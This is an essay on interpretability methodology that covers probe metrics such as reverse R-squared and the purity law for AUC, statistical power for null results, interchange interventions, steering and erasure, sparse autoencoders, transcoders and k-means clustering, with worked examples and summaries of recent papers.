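Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration are linear measures, so they are low for a layer that encodes a property faithfully along a curve. Suppose a layer encodes only pitch, as an angle θ between −180° and 180°. Its 20 units are the sines and cosines of θ, 2θ and so on up to 10θ. A linear probe for θ has a forward R-squared of 0.94. The reverse R-squared is only 0.05, not far above that of the untrained vision models, although all of the layer's variance comes from pitch.

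Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest measuring intrinsic dimension as a check. The intrinsic dimension is 1 in the example, but it would be higher in a layer with a lot of unrelated variation.

### Rebuilding a speech model's layers from known features

Reverse R-squared treats the chosen properties as a group. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of regression to compare properties with each other. Their encoding probe predicts each frame's vector in wav2vec 2.0, or each token's vector in BERT, from known features. For speech, the features are acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness, the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, grammatical features, and a fixed vector for the word.

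They then leave out one set of features at a time. The increase in unexplained variance (1 − R²) is what that set contributes beyond the others. If two sets carry the same information, leaving out either one doesn't increase the unexplained variance, so a small contribution doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. They therefore also leave out pairs of sets.

The results for the small wav2vec 2.0 show why scores from ordinary probes are hard to compare. At every layer, leaving out the acoustic features increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker labels did. The phonetic features also contributed more than the speaker labels, yet at their best layers the probes reached a balanced accuracy of 94.5% for speakers and 70.3% for phones. The speaker probe read one frame at a time and did best at the last layer, so pooling can't be the whole reason why studies disagree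 about where this model encodes speakers.

Shen and colleagues found an even clearer gap after fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 to identify speakers. In layers 9 to 12, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but without the speaker labels it explained almost none. An ordinary probe could still recognise phones in those layers with accuracy well above the baseline, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Someone relying on the phone probe could easily conclude that phonetics was still an important part of these layers.

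The encoding probe can also test whether a grammar probe's score comes only from word identity. Grammatical features improved the reconstruction of both wav2vec 2.0 and BERT representations even when word vectors were included. So word identity can't fully explain the grammar scores, unless the grammatical features supply information about the words that the word vectors lack.

Larger sets of features have an advantage in these comparisons. Reducing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their contribution to 57% of its original size. Comparing the same features across models is therefore safer than ranking different features in one model. This bias can't explain the low contribution of the speaker labels, though, because they have about 250 dimensions, one per speaker, while the acoustic set has only 25.

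### When only some inputs carry the signal

A layer can also encode a property perfectly and still give a weak probe score. Suppose we want to know whether a speech model distinguishes two regional accents, but only 30% of the clips contain a vowel that the accents pronounce differently. The other clips contain nothing that identifies the accent, so a probe can only guess on them, however good the model is.

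Hai and Li worked out the best possible AUC when only some inputs carry the signal. Let α, which they call purity, be the share of inputs that do. We scale the probe's output so that each group of scores has a standard deviation of 1. For inputs with the signal, the mean score is *s*/2 in one class and −*s*/2 in the other. For all other inputs, it is 0. AUC compares pairs with one input from each class, so there are three cases: both inputs carry the signal, only one does, or neither does.

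| Inputs in the pair that carry the signal | How often | Gap between the centres | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | α² | *s* | Φ(*s*/√2) |
| One | 2α(1 − α) | *s*/2 | Φ(*s*/(2√2)) |
| Neither | (1 − α)² | 0 | 1/2 |

Φ is the normal distribution function, and the √2 appears because the difference between two scores has twice the variance of one. Multiplying the last column by the frequencies and adding up gives the purity law:

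AUC = α²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

With a separation of 10 and 30% of inputs marked, the AUC is 0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.9998 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 0.755. If every input carried the signal, the AUC would be practically 1. Under the law's assumptions, a nonlinear probe can't do better, because the linear score already ranks the inputs in the best possible order.

Hai and Li tested the law on the same six language models as before. Probes had separated sentences perfectly in these models when every sentence contained a demographic term. When only 30% of the 300 sentences contained such a term, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 across four demographic attributes. Hai and Li attribute the remaining gap to the limited training data.

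This is good evidence that purity matters, but it hardly tests the role of separation, because the law predicts about 0.755 across the whole measured range of separations, from 8 to 40. Hai and Li also gave the unmarked sentences random labels, which guaranteed that they carried no signal. In one experiment with gender, they instead made 75% of these labels agree with occupational stereotypes. As purity fell, the AUC then levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 rather than falling to 0.5, because "neutral" sentences about nurses or engineers carry information about gender stereotypes.

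### How many test items does a null result need?

If the AUC is close to 0.5, the layer may lack the property or the test may be too small to detect it. When scores and labels are unrelated, the AUC for *n*₊ positive and *n*₋ negative test items has a standard deviation of

√[(*n*₊ + *n*₋ + 1) / (12*n*₊*n*₋)].

With 50 items of each class, the standard deviation of the AUC at chance is 0.058. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual target for statistical power, the expected AUC must be about 2.49 standard deviations (1.645 + 0.842) above 0.5, which is 0.644. The detectability threshold is the purity at which the purity law gives this AUC.

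Hai and Li also give a short formula for the threshold. For these error rates, it is 2.05 × 2.49/(*s*√*n*), where *n* is the total number of test items. The table compares this formula with the full purity law for 100 balanced test items.

| Separation | Threshold from the short formula | Threshold from the purity law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
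| 40 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The short formula is accurate only when the separation is small. Its derivation replaces 2Φ(*s*/(2√2)) − 1, which cannot exceed 1, with *s*/(2√π), which is 2.8 when *s* is 10. Hai and Li restrict the formula to cases where the AUC is only slightly above chance, but it can fail even then. With 10,000 test items, an AUC of 0.514 would be detectable, yet at a separation of 10 the formula gives only about a third of the correct threshold.

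According to the paper's appendix, the threshold no longer depends on separation once separation exceeds about 6. Every language model tested in the paper had a separation above 8, so the formula in the abstract doesn't apply to any of them.

The choice of formula affects how many test items a study needs. If 5% of inputs carry the signal and the separation is 10, the short formula gives about 100 items, while the purity law gives about 870. With 100, the chance of detecting the effect is about 22% instead of 80%. Even 870 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes the best possible probe. In simulations where Hai and Li trained the probe, detection required two to two and a half times the theoretical purity.

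### Controls for false confidence

Researchers should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input. If it scores about as well on either, the high score on the trained network is weak evidence of learning. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes language models for signs that they trained on a benchmark's questions, requires two controls. One uses random labels, and the other is the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. The classifier that detected synthetic speech from silence alone could serve as the second kind of control.

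A claim that a property dominates a layer needs reverse R-squared and its ceiling as well as the probe's score. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, show how far the two scores can diverge during training. They tried to predict how difficult each image would be for the finished network from its vectors at earlier stages. In an image classifier, training made difficulty much easier to read without making it a larger part of the layer. The squared correlation of a fitted linear probe rose from 0.011 to 0.189. A score for how well fixed random directions line up with difficulty, which is nearly the same as reverse R-squared for a single property, stayed at about 0.002.

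Significance tests on probe scores can give too many false alarms. Hai and Li ran their procedure on pure noise, where a correct test should give a false alarm 5% of the time. Cross-validation raised the rate to between 7% and 11%, because the probes for different parts of the data share training examples. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent experiments raised it to between 22% and 32%. A single held-out test set avoids both problems.

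### Controls for false absence

Before reporting that a property is absent, researchers should work out the smallest effect their test could have detected. A positive control also helps, such as Hai and Li's fully marked sentences. These showed that the probe worked and that the layer encoded the attribute, so the weaker scores on mixed text had to come from the mixture. For comparisons between two probes or layers, *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) estimates power by simulation, again with a target of 0.8. Without such an estimate, a non-significant difference may only reflect a small test set.

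The probe's settings can also hide a property. Kutluozen and colleagues first used the same penalty on large weights for every network, and the untrained base DINOv3 had a forward R-squared of 0.33. When they tuned the penalty for each network, the R-squared doubled to 0.66. The untrained network's vectors varied much less, so its probe needed larger weights, which the fixed penalty had suppressed. Researchers should therefore tune the penalty separately for each layer and network.

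When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe can check whether the information is still there. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) removed everything that a linear function of chemical composition could explain from the models' vectors. A linear probe for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, then had an R-squared of about 0, while boosted decision trees reached 0.68 to 0.95 on the same vectors. The paper treats the trees' scores as inflated and recommends linear probes. That makes sense for measuring what is linearly readable, but the trees are a better test of whether the information is gone.

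## Can other analysis tools use the structure that a probe finds?

As the first section explained, a probe can read a property that the network doesn't use. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with a tiny network that adds three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its hidden layer has three units:

*h*₁ = *i* + *j*, *h*₂ = *i* + *j* + *k*, *h*₃ = *k*.

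The output is *h*₂. A probe can read *i* + *j* from *h*₁ without error, but *h*₁ has no effect on the output. High variance wouldn't prove that the network uses a feature either, since *i* + *j* and *k* together explain all the variance in the layer and so pass the reverse prediction test.

To test whether a network uses the structure that a probe finds, Geiger and colleagues copy part of a layer from one run of the network into another, which they call an interchange intervention. Suppose we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and replace *h*₁, which is 3, with 9, its value for (4, 5, 6). If the network used *h*₁ as a running total, the output would change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6. In the same kind of test on real networks, a version of BERT trained on logic problems partly followed the expected chain of logical steps, while a weaker recurrent network did not.

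### Two perfect probes with different effects

An interchange intervention needs only a guess about where in the layer the property lies, but steering also needs a direction, because it adds a fixed vector to the activations. Researchers often take that vector from a probe's weights or use the difference between the mean activations for inputs with and without the property, as with the voicing vector.

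The addition network shows how much this choice can matter. The difference *h*₂ − *h*₃ also equals *i* + *j*, so a second probe can read the sum without using *h*₁. When *i* + *j* rises by 1 and *k* stays the same, the layer's values change by (1, 1, 0), which is the mean difference. The table assumes that all digits are equally likely.

| Direction | R-squared for *i* + *j* | Change in output when added |
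|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), first probe | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, −1), second probe | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0), mean difference | 0.89 | 1 |

The two probes are equally accurate and at right angles to each other, but only one changes the output. The mean difference changes the output too, although it is a worse probe because *k* also moves points along it.

Erasing a direction can go wrong in two ways. If we remove (1, 0, 0), the output stays the same, but the second probe can still read *i* + *j*. If we remove (1, 1, 0), no trace of *i* + *j* is left, but the output becomes *k*/2 instead of *k*, because raising *k* moves the layer along (0, 1, 1), which overlaps with the direction we removed.

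Steering works best if a property shifts the activations in the same direction for every input, later layers respond to that direction, and other properties don't share it. The phonological vectors that changed a vocoder's output nearly met these conditions. Erasure also requires that a few directions contain everything the layer encodes about the property.

### Errors that a probe can detect but steering can't correct

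Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested steering on medical exam questions, mainly with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The steering targeted a type of error that Liu calls overthinking, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts, but in another attempt reasons at length and reaches a wrong answer.

A linear probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, a weak signal given that always guessing the more common type would score 66.7%. Liu also sorted errors into three types, using directions from either probe weights or mean differences. The two sets of directions differed widely, with reported cosines of 0.23 to 0.54, but gave almost the same accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is 33.3%).

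Liu then tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions, varying the layer, the strength and the number of directions. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Adding a direction shared by all the error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The steering still changed 38% to 56% of the model's answers, and the same code successfully steered its refusals.

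Liu attributes this to overlap between the overthinking direction and directions the model needs for the task. Only about 12% of the overthinking direction was specific to overthinking, and the rest lay along a general direction between wrong and right answers. The refusal direction was 99.9% specific to refusal. This fits the result from the addition network, where erasing one sum damaged another number, but two directions are too few to establish a rule. Liu also notes that the model may need the overthinking direction itself to reason correctly.

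A small nonlinear network that edited the activations did slightly better than fixed steering. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points. A separate probe read the activations without changing them and predicted whether each answer was correct. When the model answered only the 60% of questions with the highest predicted chance of a correct answer, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

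### Do the best edits depend on the layer?

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of editing BERT's activations. BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to change or remove the encoded number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", without affecting that of the nearer noun, "keys".

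Separately trained probes checked the results. Completeness measures how fully the edit changes the target property, and selectivity measures how well it preserves the other one. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives each method's last-layer scores at the setting where its reliability is highest.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
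|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of an MLP probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP: remove the directions that linear probes find | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE: remove a subspace chosen to defeat linear probes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM and two similar nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number more linearly near its output, where few nonlinear steps remain. But this pattern depends on what the checking probes could read. Canby and colleagues measured the effect on BERT's choice of verb only in the last layer, where AlterRep reduced accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero.

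AlterRep and INLP use the same linear probes, so the large gap between them comes from how they use them. AlterRep turns a singular into a plural, which occurs in real sentences. INLP is meant to produce a subject with no number, which never occurs in English, so the checking probes were not trained on such vectors. The low scores for removal may therefore be partly due to the checking probes.

### Sparse autoencoders

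Probes and steering begin with a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its own features without labels. It rewrites each activation vector as

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where the directions *d* are the same for every input and nearly all the amounts *z* are zero. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping the number or total size of the active features low.

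A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes much more about geometry than a linear probe does, because the whole layer has to consist of fixed directions, with only a few active at a time. Training also favours features that reduce reconstruction error. In the first section's example, two classes differ along a low-variance axis. A linear probe separates them easily, but an SAE could leave out the difference between them with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

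SAEs can fail even when the data fits their assumption exactly, with each input combining a few directions from a fixed set. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. A linear probe could still learn a rare feature with enough labelled examples.

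A layer may also have several equally good dictionaries. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated song about interpretability research, points out that a common penalty adds up the sizes of the active features, so the penalty is the same whether a concept is encoded in one feature or split across several. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that many features rarely reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different random start, but that these features lie in subspaces that do reappear. This instability matters a lot to a researcher who wants to interpret or edit individual features, but it doesn't affect a linear probe, which can read a subspace whichever axes describe it.

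Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper. More than half of the features were consistent across random starts, and some responded to specific sounds such as laughter or whispering. By adjusting features, they cut Whisper's rate of false speech detections by 70%, with almost no increase in transcription errors. To erase a concept, they had to remove 19% to 27% of the features. That is a large share for a dictionary meant to give each concept a few features, although Aparin and colleagues present it as good separation of concepts.

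### Do trained SAEs beat random ones?

Korznikov's team also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, mainly on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One baseline had fixed random dictionary directions, and another had a random encoder, the part that computes the amounts *z*. A third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, let each dictionary direction move as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

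The baselines scored about as well as trained SAEs on three common measures. Interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict when a feature would be active from a short description of it, was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from the single most relevant feature, gave 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for trained SAEs. Causal editing gave 0.73 for the baselines and 0.72 for trained SAEs. This test swaps feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model changes the country but keeps the language.

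The soft-frozen baseline is not fully random, because its dictionary still has a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions. When the directions were fully frozen, the explained variance of one SAE design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the causal editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

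Fully frozen directions matched trained ones on sparse probing, with a score of 0.70. But that test uses only the amounts *z*, and the encoder that computes them was still trained. With a random encoder, the score was 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An SAE with 73,728 features probably has a few that match a concept by chance, much as a wide random layer can support an accurate probe.

Unreliable measures are also part of the problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds. For single-feature sparse probing, two scores had to differ by about 0.035 to be reliably distinguished, more than the 0.03 gap between the trained SAEs and the baselines. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 needed a difference of only 0.004, so it would be better for repeating the comparison. At some settings, two other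 common measures got worse as the SAE trained.

Other tests do separate trained SAEs from random ones:

- *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites a test by Makelov and colleagues that uses a few features to control how a language model decides which person a sentence refers to. Frozen dictionaries did markedly worse than trained ones.
- In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which evaluates SAEs by removing features, a trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by a factor of only 1.19.
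- *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched features of an image model to labelled concepts. The matching scores dropped sharply for untrained SAEs and for random activations, although some older measures barely changed.

The random baselines are therefore good evidence against several popular measures, but they are only weak evidence that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a judgment on SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that, with better feature labels, SAEs can steer language models about as well as a baseline that trains small additions to the model's weights.

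A separate control randomises the network instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features from random language models were about as interpretable as those from trained ones. Like a probe's score, an interpretable feature can therefore reflect structure in the input.

SAE features don't improve ordinary probing either. According to the same survey, Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on SAE features with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changed conditions, and ordinary logistic regression did better on average in every setting.

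### Transcoders and stable embeddings

A transcoder also uses a sparse dictionary, but it predicts the next layer's vectors instead of rebuilding its input. Each feature reads one direction in the first layer and writes another in the next. The method assumes that the computation between the layers breaks down into a few separately active steps.

In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (ICML 2026), Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on seven frozen audio encoders. The transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but they revealed no class-specific routes between layers in Whisper-S, a version of the Whisper speech recogniser. Across all pairs of layers, the correlation between explained variance and feature specificity was only 0.123.

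A transcoder can easily achieve high explained variance because a transformer layer adds an update to the vector it receives. If the update is unrelated to that vector and makes up 1% of the next layer's variance, copying the old vector gives an R-squared of 0.99. A transcoder should therefore be compared with a plain copy before its R-squared counts as evidence that it has captured the computation.

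The same study found that an embedding can look stable while the features in it change. When the researchers corrupted the audio, Whisper-S's embeddings kept almost the same direction, but the sparse features that its classifier relied on became inactive. Whisper-S also had the largest drop in score. Suppose an embedding has a length of 10, with a component of 1 along the direction that identifies a siren. If noise removes that component, the evidence for the siren is gone, but the cosine between the old and new embeddings is still 0.995.

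In a version of CLAP, the model that matches recordings with text, the evidence was concentrated in about eight SAE features on average. In the speech encoders, it was spread over more features, each of which tended to respond to several things. Editing a few features should therefore be easier in CLAP, even if linear probes work equally well in both kinds of encoder.

### Clustering

K-means clustering places each vector in the group with the nearest centre, so it can find classes only if they account for much of the distance between points. In the example with a low-variance class axis, k-means with two clusters would split the points along the irrelevant high-variance axis, so each cluster would contain about half of each class. A linear probe can give that axis a weight of zero, but k-means includes it in every distance.

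Ersoy, Mousi and colleagues used k-means to compare speech and text models in *From Words to Waves*. They averaged the frames of each spoken word, grouped the vectors in each layer into 600 clusters, and checked whether at least 90% of the words in a cluster belonged to one linguistic category, such as a part of speech. In HuBERT, clusters that met this threshold appeared in the middle layers, peaked in number in the upper layers, and declined at the very top. In BERT, they were present from the first layers, as expected, because its input is already divided into words or parts of words.

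Ersoy and colleagues conclude that speech models devote less capacity to linguistic categories than text models do. The clusters are weak evidence for this, because speech vectors also vary with the speaker and the surrounding sounds. That variation can prevent k-means from finding a category even when a linear probe can read it just as well. Clustering is better suited to finding which differences dominate a layer than to showing that a category is absent.

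### Which structure serves every tool?

Structure is useful to the widest range of analysis tools when the classes are compact and far apart, and their centres differ along directions that other properties don't share. The table compares this case with less favourable ones, assuming enough training data.

| Structure in the layer | Linear probe | Steering and erasure | SAEs and transcoders | K-means clustering |
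|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact classes in separate, high-variance directions | Works | Work if later layers use those directions | Likely to find the classes | Works |
| Separable classes in a low-variance direction | Works | May have no effect | Likely to miss the classes | Usually fails |
| Separable classes in a direction shared with other properties | Works | Likely to change the other properties too | May mix the properties or split them across features | Depends on which property dominates |
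| A number encoded along a curve | Works if the curve bends only slightly | A straight step can leave the curve | May use several features for one property | Cuts the curve into pieces |

The second and third rows describe structure that a probe can use but the other tools often can't. A more accurate probe doesn't solve this, because a probe can use any small difference that predicts the label. Before steering with a direction, researchers can check how much of the layer's variance it explains and how much it overlaps with the directions of other properties.
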